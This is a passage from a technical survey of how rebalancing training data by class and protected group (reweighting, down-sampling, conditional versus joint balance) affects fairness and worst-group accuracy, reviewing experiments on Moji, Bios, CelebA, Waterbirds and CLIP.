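Kamiran and Calders changed only the training data and measured parity on unaltered test data in ten-fold cross-validation. Reweighing reduced the parity gap and kept accuracy high, but two other methods offered better trade-offs. One changes the labels of some borderline people. The other, preferential sampling, gives each cell the same total as reweighing but duplicates or discards the examples nearest the cut-off. With a decision tree, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell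 from 86.1% to 84.3%.

Preferential sampling and reweighing produce the same cell shares but different results, because sampling near the cut-off also changes the mix of people within each cell. Demographic parity can therefore depend on which examples are repeated as well as how much each cell counts.

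## Experiments that vary the training distribution step by step

The experiments so far compare a skewed dataset with one or two balanced versions of it. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues shift the training data step by step towards balance and then past it. They train new models at each step and test them all on the same data.

### Mixing in a balanced target

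A parameter α sets how far the training distribution moves from the original P towards the target Q:

P′(y,z) = (1 − α) · P(y,z) + α · Q(y,z)

The data keep their original shares at α = 0, match the target at α = 1, and reverse the original imbalance at α = 2. Sampling with replacement fills each cell to the required size.

With CB as the target, only the split within each class moves. Women make up about 90% of the nurses in Bios, so their share of the nurses in the training data is

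0.9 · (1 − α) + 0.5 · α

or 90% at α = 0, 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. Nurses remain 4.8% of the training data throughout. The same formula applies to every occupation, so at α = 2 about 90% of the rappers are women.

With JB as the target, each of the 56 cells moves towards 1/56 of the data, or 1.79%. Female nurses start at 4.35% and male nurses at 0.44%. At α = 2 the formula gives female nurses a negative share, 2 × 1.79 − 4.35 = −0.77%. Han and colleagues replace negative shares with zero and rescale the rest, so all the remaining nurses are men.

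The largest occupations disappear sooner. Based on the published cell counts, male professors reach zero at α = 1.12 and female professors at 1.15, while physicians of both genders are gone by 1.54. A model trained at α = 2 therefore sees no professors or physicians, although they make up 40% of the original training biographies. CB with two groups can't remove an occupation this way, because α = 2 only swaps the groups' shares. Past α = 1, both CB and JB reverse the gender skew within occupations, but JB also removes whole occupations.

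### Four settings on Moji

The Moji tweets have two sentiment classes and two dialects, so Han and colleagues could directly set the percentage of tweets in each of the four combinations. They varied either the correlation between sentiment and dialect or the ratio of happy to sad tweets, and held the other fixed. The table gives the four percentages at both ends of each range, in the order happy African American, happy Standard American, sad African American, sad Standard American.

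| What varies | What stays fixed | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Equal classes | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 40, 10, 10, 40 |
| Class ratio | No correlation | 10, 10, 40, 40 | 40, 40, 10, 10 |
| Correlation | 90% happy | 9, 81, 9, 1 | 81, 9, 1, 9 |
| Class ratio | 90% skew in each class | 9, 1, 9, 81 | 81, 9, 1, 9 |

Besides the plain model, the experiments include models trained with down-sampling, reweighting and several other debiasing methods. One of these, the global loss penalty, pulls each cell's loss towards the overall average.

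When the correlation varied and the classes were equal in size, the plain model's accuracy and fairness both changed greatly. For most of the debiased models, they hardly changed. The exception was null-space projection, which doesn't take the class into account.

By contrast, when the class ratio varied without any correlation, fairness (1 − GAP) stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90 for all the models, a GAP of about 10 to 18 points. A surplus of sad tweets makes a model less likely to predict "happy", but it does so for both dialects alike. Most models' accuracy did depend strongly on the class ratio. The exceptions were reweighting and the global penalty, which clearly did best.

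This setting also allows a clean comparison of CB with JB. The two dialects already have equal shares within each class, so down-sampling to CB leaves the training data unchanged, while reweighting to JB equalises the classes. Training on JB therefore gave higher accuracy on Moji's test set, with little difference in fairness.

When 90% of the tweets were happy and the correlation varied, fairness stayed steady for down-sampling, reweighting and the global penalty, but changed with the correlation for the other methods. Reweighting and the global penalty again had the best accuracy. The share of tweets in African American English also rose from 18% to 82% across this range, so the correlation wasn't the only thing that changed.

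In the last setting, the odds ratio between class and dialect was 81 at every step. Fairness changed little with the class ratio, except for the plain model and null-space projection. Accuracy changed a lot, except with reweighting and the global penalty.

A similar test on tissue images suggests that more data from the common class can help up to a point. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) used 100 images for the rare class and took 90% of them from one hospital site, which supplied 10% of the common class. Adding images of the common class at first raised the average accuracy over the four class-site cells, because the model learned better features. The average fell when there were 30 times as many common images as rare ones.

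### The Bios curves

For Bios, Han and colleagues drew training sets of about 30,000 biographies. At α = 1 under joint balance, each combination of profession and gender has about 536 biographies. There are only 88 female rappers to draw from, so each one's biography appears about six times.

As α rose from 0 to 1 under JB, fairness improved but accuracy did not. From 1 to 2, the plain model's fairness fell substantially and its accuracy dropped sharply. Han and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the test set, which keeps the original shares. This effect is much larger than a reversed skew alone would produce, because some cells vanish from the training data. Once α passes 1.15, the training data contains no professors, so the model can't recognise the 30% of people in the test set who are professors.

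The CB curves were much flatter, with most methods getting similar results at every α. Only null-space projection's fairness was sensitive to the gender skew. Down-sampling did worse than the rest because it discarded so much data. Adversarial training did best. It ignores the occupation, so the number of classes doesn't affect it.

### Target and method change together

This study pairs down-sampling with CB and reweighting with JB, which mixes the effects of target and method. The two targets coincide on the original Moji data, so the results there show the effect of the method alone. Down-sampling reached an accuracy of 75.9 with a gap of 13.1 points, and reweighting reached 76.0 with a gap of 13.8. The plain model had an accuracy of 72.5 and a gap of 39.2. Discarding 60% of the tweets did almost no harm, because 40,000 were left.

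The choice of balancing method matters more on Bios. At the original gender shares, down-sampling 30,000 biographies to conditional balance leaves about 4,300, including about 15 rappers. The poor results from this small sample are therefore weak evidence against conditional balance as a target.

The loss penalties allow a fairer comparison because both use the same method. The class-wise penalty reduces the difference between the two groups' losses within each class, much as CB weights the groups equally within each class. The global penalty also reduces differences in loss between classes, much as JB also balances the classes. The global penalty did better on Moji when the classes were unequal, and on Bios when both classes and genders were skewed. The class-wise penalty did better on Bios when only the gender split varied. Han and colleagues attribute this to the global penalty also correcting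 for class imbalance.

### The test set favours a matching training set

Moji's balanced test set matches the JB distribution, while the Bios test set keeps its natural class shares, as CB does. Accuracy therefore favours JB on Moji and CB on Bios, regardless of how either distribution affects fairness.

Suppose that 90% of the training tweets are happy, and that one feature separates the classes equally well in both dialects. Within each class, the feature is normally distributed with unit variance, and its mean is 1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones. An ideal classifier trained on JB data predicts "happy" when the feature is above 0. One trained on CB data, where happy tweets still outnumber sad ones 9 to 1, uses a cut-off of −(log 9)/2 = −1.10.

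| Training target | Recall, happy | Recall, sad | Accuracy, 90% happy test set | Accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 98% | 46% | 93% | 72% |
| JB | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

CB is nine points more accurate on the first test set (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 46 = 93) and 12 points less accurate on the second. The recall gap between the dialects is zero in every case, so these large differences in accuracy don't reflect differences in fairness.

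The relevant test set resembles deployment, and it may match neither the training data nor a balanced set. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) argues that the correlation between class and group is usually higher in training data than in deployment. Its analysis shows that a high correlation in training worsens the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for any fair training method, and it proposes changing the training distribution before fair training.

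The mix of groups and classes in the test set affects how reliably an experiment can measure a fixed model's TPR gap, though it doesn't change the gap's expected value. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) finds that equal opportunity is more sensitive to class imbalance than comparing the groups' accuracies is. When the test set has few positives, the gap is calculated from only a small number of people.

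### When equal shares are not the fairest

On Moji, the plain model was fairer after training with a mild reverse skew, in which 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English, than after training on exactly equal cells. The original share is 80%, so 40% corresponds to α = (80 − 40)/30 = 1.33. The result agrees with the earlier test of the same skew, which used reweighting and down-sampling.

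The setting without correlation supports the same conclusion, since GAP never fell below about 10 points there. At a share of 40%, the odds ratio between dialect and sentiment is 4/9, compared with 16 in the original data and 1 at balance. Training at this ratio pushes the model slightly against any link between dialect and sentiment in the frozen encoder. The loss penalties can go past balance without a preset ratio, because they adjust each cell's weight during training and can even make it negative.

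There is little reason to expect 40% to work elsewhere. Under joint balance on Bios, fairness fell when α rose above 1, although the deleted occupations make that result hard to compare with the one on Moji.

### Empty cells and intersecting groups

All these methods need examples in every cell. If one cell is empty, down-sampling to JB discards the whole training set, and computing the JB weight for that cell requires dividing by zero. Copying examples can't fill an empty cell either, and when cells are small, it can make the training set much larger. Raising every Bios cell to the size of the largest would produce 2.4 million biographies, nine times the original number.

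Han and colleagues ran into this problem with 2,883 Facebook posts that annotators had rated for emotional intensity. They divided the ratings into four bins, which they treated as classes. When they down-sampled by bin and gender, the correlation between predicted and true ratings was 0.00, compared with 0.63 for the plain model and 0.62 with reweighting.

FairBatch, a method that adjusts how often each cell is sampled during training, failed on Bios under JB at α = 1.75 and α = 2. It stops with an error when a batch contains no examples from a cell it needs. Judging by the cell counts, it probably still ran at α = 1.5 because every occupation left in the data had both men and women, although professors of both genders were already missing. At α = 1.75 there are male nurses but no female nurses, so FairBatch has no second group to compare.

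Empty cells are much more likely when there are several protected attributes. Five binary attributes define 32 groups, which makes 896 cells with 28 occupations. If gender is one of the five attributes, the 88 female rappers would fall into 16 of these cells, an average of 5.5 per cell. Han and colleagues warn that resampling and reweighting may not be suitable in such cases.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) tests a method that controls gaps for single attributes, pairs of attributes and subgroups. On a synthetic version of Adult with very small subgroups, the method achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with, especially when the permitted gaps were small.

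### Separating correlation from under-representation

*Change is Hard* (2023) uses "attribute imbalance" for cases where a group is rare in every class, and "spurious correlation" for cases where it is rare only in some classes, provided the correlation is absent from the test data. Conditional balance and joint balance each correct both problems at once, so experiments on naturally skewed data can't show which correction helped.

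Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, varied the two separately. They used 50,000 images of handwritten digits, half even and half odd, and trained models to recognise the even ones. Background colour was the protected attribute, with blue as the disadvantaged group. The test set always had equal cells. The table shows results for two plain models, a fully connected network and a convolutional one.

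| Blue share of even and odd digits | Blue even digits | Accuracy, fully connected | TPR gap | Accuracy, convolutional | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 12,500 | 95% | 3 | 96% | 2 |
| 10%, 10% | 2,500 | 94% | 6 | 96% | 2 |
| 1%, 1% | 250 | 84% | 48 | 96% | 4 |
| 0.1%, 0.1% | 25 | 77% | 28 | 93% | 15 |
| 10%, 90% | 2,500 | 81% | 37 | 88% | 26 |
| 1%, 99% | 250 | 56% | 73 | 56% | 78 |

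The second and fifth rows have the same number of blue even digits, but the convolutional network's gap is 2 points in the row without correlation and 26 in the row with it. With 250 such digits, the gap is 4 points without correlation and 78 with it. The cell's small size therefore explains little of the harm in the correlated cases, where colour helped predict the label.

Under-representation hurt the fully connected network much more. Its TPR gap shrinks from the third row to the fourth only because the errors move to the other class, where the FPR gap grows from 4 to 54 points. Reweighing wouldn't change the data in the first four rows, since class and colour are already independent there. In the third row, CB and JB would give each blue image 50 times its original weight.

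Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from the small share of blue images or their small number. They kept the blue share at 0.1% and made the dataset 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. The convolutional network's gap went from 15 points to 4, then to 21 and 22, and they concluded that the share mattered more than the number. The evidence is weak because the gap first shrank and then grew, each result comes from only three runs, and the largest dataset must reuse the same digits many times. An adversarially trained network's gap fell from 12 points to 7.

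The experiments on Adult are less informative than they look. They varied the disadvantaged group's share by changing the ages that defined it, from 25–43 to 32–35 and then 71–74, while the people in the training set and their incomes stayed the same. The plain network's TPR gap rose from 8 to 10 to 23 points, but this mostly reflects how well nearly the same model performs on different age groups. The last test set had only 208 people.

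### Recent experiments of the same design

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data unchanged. Removing people at random keeps the group's base rate the same. In a separate experiment, they relabelled some of the group's positives as negatives, which lowers its base rate and strengthens the correlation between class and group. The table gives gaps in true positive rate (TPR) in percentage points. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts the protected group from the other features.

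| Dataset and group | Original | 80% removed | All removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All relabelled | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Compas, African Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women in Adult did as much damage as removing every woman. Relabelling had little effect where the group is hard to predict from the features, and removing the features that best predict the group also weakened the effect. Relabelling isn't exactly comparable to correlation, because it also puts examples that are truly positive into the negative cell. Balancing can correct the cell counts, but the wrong labels remain.

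In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) study why a group's share of the data matters in some datasets and not others. They varied that share from 0% to 100% of the fine-tuning data in 11 steps, keeping the total size fixed. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the data included none from that source.

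The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, among examples of the same class, predicted these differences better than the group's original share, the model's initial accuracy on it, or its class imbalance. None of those three predicted them consistently. Alloula and colleagues measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that an example falls in any one region of the representation. If the distance is at most ε in each class, changing the group shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

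The same condition limits the TPR gap. The inputs that a classifier labels positive form one such region, so the groups' TPRs can differ by at most ε. When this condition makes it safe to ignore group shares, CB and JB also have little gap to close. In two large X-ray models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by image type raised average accuracy within groups by two to three points.

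Some gaps between groups persist whatever each group's share of the training data. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set in steps of 5%, and attributes the remaining disparities to one group being harder to learn. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with exact ratios of sex and age and used a balanced test set. Differences between men and women mostly followed the training ratio, but the model performed best on younger patients whatever the age mix, and a balanced mix gave its best results for the youngest.

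## Image classifiers and accuracy for the worst-served group

Most of the experiments so far trained a small network on frozen features or a logistic regression on tabular data. Image researchers often train every layer of a large network, so balancing can change the features as well as how the last layer uses them. A large network can also fit every training example, in which case CB or JB weights on the loss may have almost no effect.

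### Equal numbers of men and women for each label

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, to recognise objects in COCO and actions in imSitu. They used the training sets described earlier, in which α limits the gender ratio for each label and α = 1 comes close to CB's equal shares.

They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess whether an image shows a man or a woman. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy given only the true labels, and model leakage is its accuracy given only the classifier's outputs. Random guessing would score 50%. Mistakes in the labels make gender harder to guess, so for a fair comparison they randomly corrupted the true labels to match the classifier's accuracy. Bias amplification is model leakage minus the leakage of the corrupted labels.

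| Dataset and limit | Training images | Dataset leakage | Leakage of corrupted labels | Model leakage | Amplification | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, none | 22,826 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 58.2 |
| COCO, α = 3 | 17,474 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 67.8 | 10.3 | 57.0 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 15,473 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 9.7 | 56.2 |
| COCO, α = 1 | 6,156 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 48.2 |
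| imSitu, none | 24,301 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 41.0 |
| imSitu, α = 3 | 21,143 | 68.1 | 56.0 | 75.8 | 19.8 | 39.2 |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 19,149 | 68.2 | 55.7 | 75.5 | 19.7 | 37.5 |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 14,684 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 34.6 |

At α = 1, gender can barely be predicted from the labels, but it can still be predicted from the classifier's outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear more often in pictures of women. If the network treats children as a sign of cooking, it will predict cooking more often for women. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so balancing the labels leaves many such correlations in place.

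However, amplification is an imperfect measure of unfairness. The attacker received the classifier's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels for the dataset, and raw scores can contain traces of gender that never change a prediction. The experiment shows that gender remains detectable, but not how large the TPR gap is. Balancing did reduce model leakage, by seven points on COCO and two on imSitu. Amplification stayed level because the leakage of the corrupted labels fell by about as much.

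Adversarial training worked better, cutting amplification on the full COCO data to 4.6 with a precision of 56.4. Combining it with α = 1 cut amplification further, to 2.5, but lowered precision to 43.7. Even blacking out every person in the COCO images left amplification at 5.3, so some information about gender comes from the surroundings.

### What the worst-cell benchmarks measure

Later image research turned to worst-cell accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where the model does worst. The two main datasets are CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the attribute. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the attribute. Background isn't a protected attribute, but the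 statistical problem is the same.

In this literature, "group balancing" means joint balance (JB), while "class balancing" equalises only the classes. The table shows how each scheme would divide the total weight.

| Cell | Training images | Original | Class balancing | CB | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 25.9% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 42.5% | 25% |
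| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 38.4% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 38.4% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 11.6% | 25% |

The influence of blond men increases about ninefold under conditional balance and 29-fold under joint balance. Blond women lose half their influence under conditional balance but gain influence under joint balance.

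With two classes, the accuracy in a cell is either a group's TPR or one minus its FPR, so if the worst-cell accuracy is 85%, neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can exceed 15 points. But worst-cell accuracy also falls when a model does badly on one class, even if it does so equally for every group. In the earlier example with 90% happy tweets, neither model had a recall gap, but worst-cell accuracy would be 46% for the model trained on CB data and 84% for the one trained on JB data. JB therefore tends to score better than CB on this measure for reasons unrelated to equal opportunity.

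### Balancing classes and balancing cells

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared class balancing with JB on these two datasets and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation.

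Their "reweighting" is what this report calls upsampling. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-cell accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-cell accuracy on the test data.

| Training data | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
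| Class balancing, upsampled | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class balancing, down-sampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| JB, upsampled | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| JB, down-sampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |

Joint balance (JB) beats class balancing on every dataset, whichever method is used to balance the data. Down-sampling to JB leaves only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds, but it does about as well as upsampling. On Bios, down-sampling to JB lowered accuracy by 16 points. Classifying 28 occupations takes far more examples than a two-class task with a pretrained network.

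Differences of two or three points between methods in the table are weak evidence because they could be noise. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so down-sampling by class removes only 309 of 206,175 examples. The resulting model should match the unbalanced one, but it scored 2.7 points lower. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 85% for that group has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

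Equal cells are not always best for worst-group accuracy either. Idrissi and colleagues also ran group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps moving weight to the cell with the highest loss. It reached 78.0 on MultiNLI, eight points above the better JB result. They suggest that negation helps with only a small part of that dataset, so forcing full balance does more harm than good.

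### CB is missing from these comparisons

None of these studies compares CB with JB on classes of unequal size. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing CB, but their procedure lets the class shares change, and they didn't train on JB data. Idrissi and colleagues tested unbalanced data, class balancing alone, and class balancing combined with equal attribute shares within each class. They didn't test CB, which equalizes attribute shares within each class but keeps the original class sizes.

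On CelebA, this leaves open whether JB helps blond men by giving them the same weight as blond women or by giving blond people as a whole more weight. Class balancing alone achieved 3.2 points of JB's 4.6-point gain with upsampling, but only 0.2 of 5.9 points with downsampling. The first result suggests that most of the gain comes from giving blond people more weight, while the second suggests that it comes from weighting blond men and women equally. Both results measure worst-cell accuracy, so the TPR gap between blond men and blond women could still be smaller under CB than under JB.

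MultiNLI is a partial exception because its classes are equal in size, which makes joint balance and conditional balance nearly the same distribution. The gains there were 2.0 points with upsampling and 1.3 with down-sampling, both smaller than the unexplained 2.7-point difference.

### When a network fits every example

The choice between weighting and discarding matters more in large networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of increasing size with joint-balance weights on the loss. On CelebA, their narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst cell's training images and 25.6% of its test images. Wider networks fitted all the training images, but their worst-cell test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-cell error of 26.6%, while no model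 that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average error fell as networks grew on both datasets.

Logistic regression shows why the weights stop working. Let mᵢ be the margin of example i, meaning how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and let t be the overall scale of the model's scores. The weighted loss on the example is

wᵢ · log(1 + e^(−t·mᵢ))

If the model classifies every training example correctly, all the margins are positive and it can keep lowering the loss by increasing t. For large t, the loss is approximately

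wᵢ · e^(−t·mᵢ) = e^(−t·mᵢ + log wᵢ)

An example's weight adds a constant to the exponent in its loss, while the margin term grows without limit as training continues. Under joint balance, a blond man in CelebA has 52 times the weight of a woman who isn't blond, but log 52 is only about 4. The examples with the smallest margins eventually account for almost all of the loss, and training approaches the boundary that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This max-margin boundary is the same for any positive weights.

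Weighting to CB, weighting to JB and not weighting therefore lead to the same linear classifier in the limit. The earlier equation for average scores also no longer distinguishes between these options, because scores of 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative satisfy it with any weights. The proof covers linear models that can separate the training data. Deep networks behave similarly in these experiments, but weights can still matter if training stops early or a penalty keeps the scores small.

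Many boundaries fit all the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours those that require memorising fewer examples. A network that predicts hair colour from gender has to memorise the exceptions, such as blond men, while one that relies on the hair itself has to memorise every picture in which the hair is hard to see. If the exceptions are rare enough, relying on gender takes less memorisation. For a linear version of this problem, with at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples in the majority cells, they prove that a large enough model has a worst-cell error of at least two thirds, while a small model trained with example weights has one below a quarter.

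Down-sampling changes this comparison because it removes most of the majority examples that a network relying on the hair would have to memorise. After down-sampling to JB, the large CelebA network had a worst-cell error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small weighted network's errors were 25.6% and 11.3% respectively, although it trained on about 30 times as much data.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same contrast when they allowed only weak regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely) and no early stopping. Mean worst-cell accuracy fell by 12 points with upsampled joint balance and by 1.5 points with downsampled joint balance. The lead over unbalanced training shrank from 4.9 to 2.3 points with upsampling but grew from 5.3 to 13.2 points with downsampling.

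They also point out that a short run of upsampling resembles down-sampling, because the network trains on each image of a blond man many times before it has covered all the majority images. They say their best CelebA run stopped after three passes through the data, and they estimate that it had covered 44% of the majority images. By their formula and the cell counts, one pass would cover about 44% and three would cover about 82%, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

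### How discarded examples can distort the boundary

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation, based on extreme examples. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with unit variance in each of two classes, and the class means are far enough apart that the training examples don't overlap. One class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100. The max-margin cut-off lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. The most extreme of 10,000 examples lies on average 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 100 lies 2.5 from it. The cut-off is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the smaller class, which raises that class's test error. Cutting both classes to 100 examples puts the cut-off midway between the two means on average.

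When the cells differ in size, the larger ones tilt the boundary instead, so it depends partly on the misleading attribute. Neither effect occurs if the feature is uniformly distributed, because more data then barely extends its range. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the main features of Waterbirds and found tails that don't look uniform. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for the gain.

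They also retrained only the last layer of a fine-tuned network on data down-sampled to JB. Worst-cell accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. These gains are much larger than those of Idrissi and colleagues because the unbalanced models scored lower, while the balanced results are similar. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by worst-cell accuracy, and their unbalanced models scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Much of the apparent benefit of balancing therefore depends on how well researchers tune the unbalanced model.

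Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. The test sets probably explain the difference. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and the class shares are close to those in training, so it nearly matches conditional balance. CelebA's test set has a mix of groups similar to that of its training data.

Neither explanation helps to choose between CB and JB, because in both papers' theory of unequal cells the two classes are the same size, which makes CB and JB the same target.

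### Class balancing in long training runs

Unlike CB, JB corrects for class size, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) show in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this correction can cause problems by itself. They fine-tuned large pretrained networks without early stopping, until the networks closely fitted the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling the smaller class or weighting its loss made worst-cell accuracy collapse during training, to about the level reached with unbalanced training or lower.

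LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the rare cell in the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. Class balancing draws each blond man 5.7 times as often as each person who isn't blond. Conditional balance would draw him about 9 times as often as each woman who isn't blond, and joint balance about 52 times as often. If LaBonte and colleagues are right, long runs of upsampling should be riskier under joint balance than under conditional balance, although they didn't test either target.

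Down-sampling by class avoided the collapse on CelebA, where it keeps all the blond men. It hurt performance on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. A mixture of down-sampling and upsampling worked better on that dataset. Discarding landbirds until there were two for every waterbird, then upsampling the waterbirds, gave a worst-cell accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a mixture with a ratio of three to one was best, at 77.6%.

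With suitable class balancing, larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-cell accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues had found the opposite with joint-balance weights, so size alone doesn't determine whether a network fails on rare cells.

Another approach is to train for a wider margin on rare cells. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed that fairness on CelebA carried over to new images much less well than accuracy did, with a gap between training and test results more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error. Their method subtracts an amount Δ from the score of the true class during training, with a larger Δ for small cells. For large margins, however, this multiplies the loss by about e^Δ, so it acts like a weight and may likewise lose its effect if training continues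 long enough. They mention an earlier argument that such adjustments must multiply the score instead of subtracting from it, but they consider its setting different from theirs.

### Fine-tuning since 2025

Recent work confirms that the balancing method matters in fine-tuning. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* fine-tuned Swin-Tiny, a small image network, and retrained its last layer on data balanced across cells. Downsampling, upsampling and weighting all aim at joint balance, but their worst-cell accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA differed greatly. Average accuracy hardly changed in a related comparison of class-balancing methods, so a developer who checked only the average would miss such differences.

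*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each training example. Across the four benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues used, its worst-cell accuracy was on average one point higher than that of last-layer retraining on balanced data, a modest gain given the noise in these benchmarks. Most weights in common cells were close to zero, while those in rare cells spread towards high values. Because the weights vary within a cell, they can change its mix of features, which CB and JB can't do.

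*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing robustness, cites research in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset made pretrained models significantly more robust than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) used training subsets of 100 to 50,000 images of coloured handwritten digits. Rebalancing helped more as the link between digit and colour grew stronger, with up to 99% of the images in the majority colour.

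A dataset can also be balanced by adding images instead of discarding them. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru (2025) combined two face datasets and filled demographic gaps with photographs from other collections. The class is gender and the protected groups are racial. Training a small image network on the new dataset instead of the next-best one cut the maximum TPR gap between racial groups by more than half, and accuracy fell only slightly. But new photographs also change the poses, lighting and image quality within each cell, so the improvement may not come from the balanced shares alone.

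All these results depend on which groups the developer chooses to balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) derives the training distribution that resampling produces for different groupings. Each chosen group gets the same share of the data, but the subgroups within it keep their proportions. For example, if a developer balances combinations of hair colour and gender but ignores age, older men remain as rare among blond men as before.

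### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used type of image-text model, learns from images and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text match. To classify an image, a user compares it with candidate descriptions such as "nurse" or "pilot". Users can choose any description, so there is no complete set of cells to balance.

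Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested a form of balancing that resembles CB. They trained more than 150 models, mostly on a billion image-text pairs each. Their algorithm assigns each pair a weight q so that, for every gender indicator s and occupation indicator y,

E[q · (s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q · (s − π) · y] ≈ 0

where E is the average over the data and π is the desired share of that gender. With π = 1/2, the second condition gives men and women equal weight within each occupation, as CB does. Nothing fixes the occupation sizes exactly, but the algorithm keeps the weights as even as it can, whereas JB would make all occupations equally common. The weights then served as sampling probabilities, and about 10% of the pairs dropped out.

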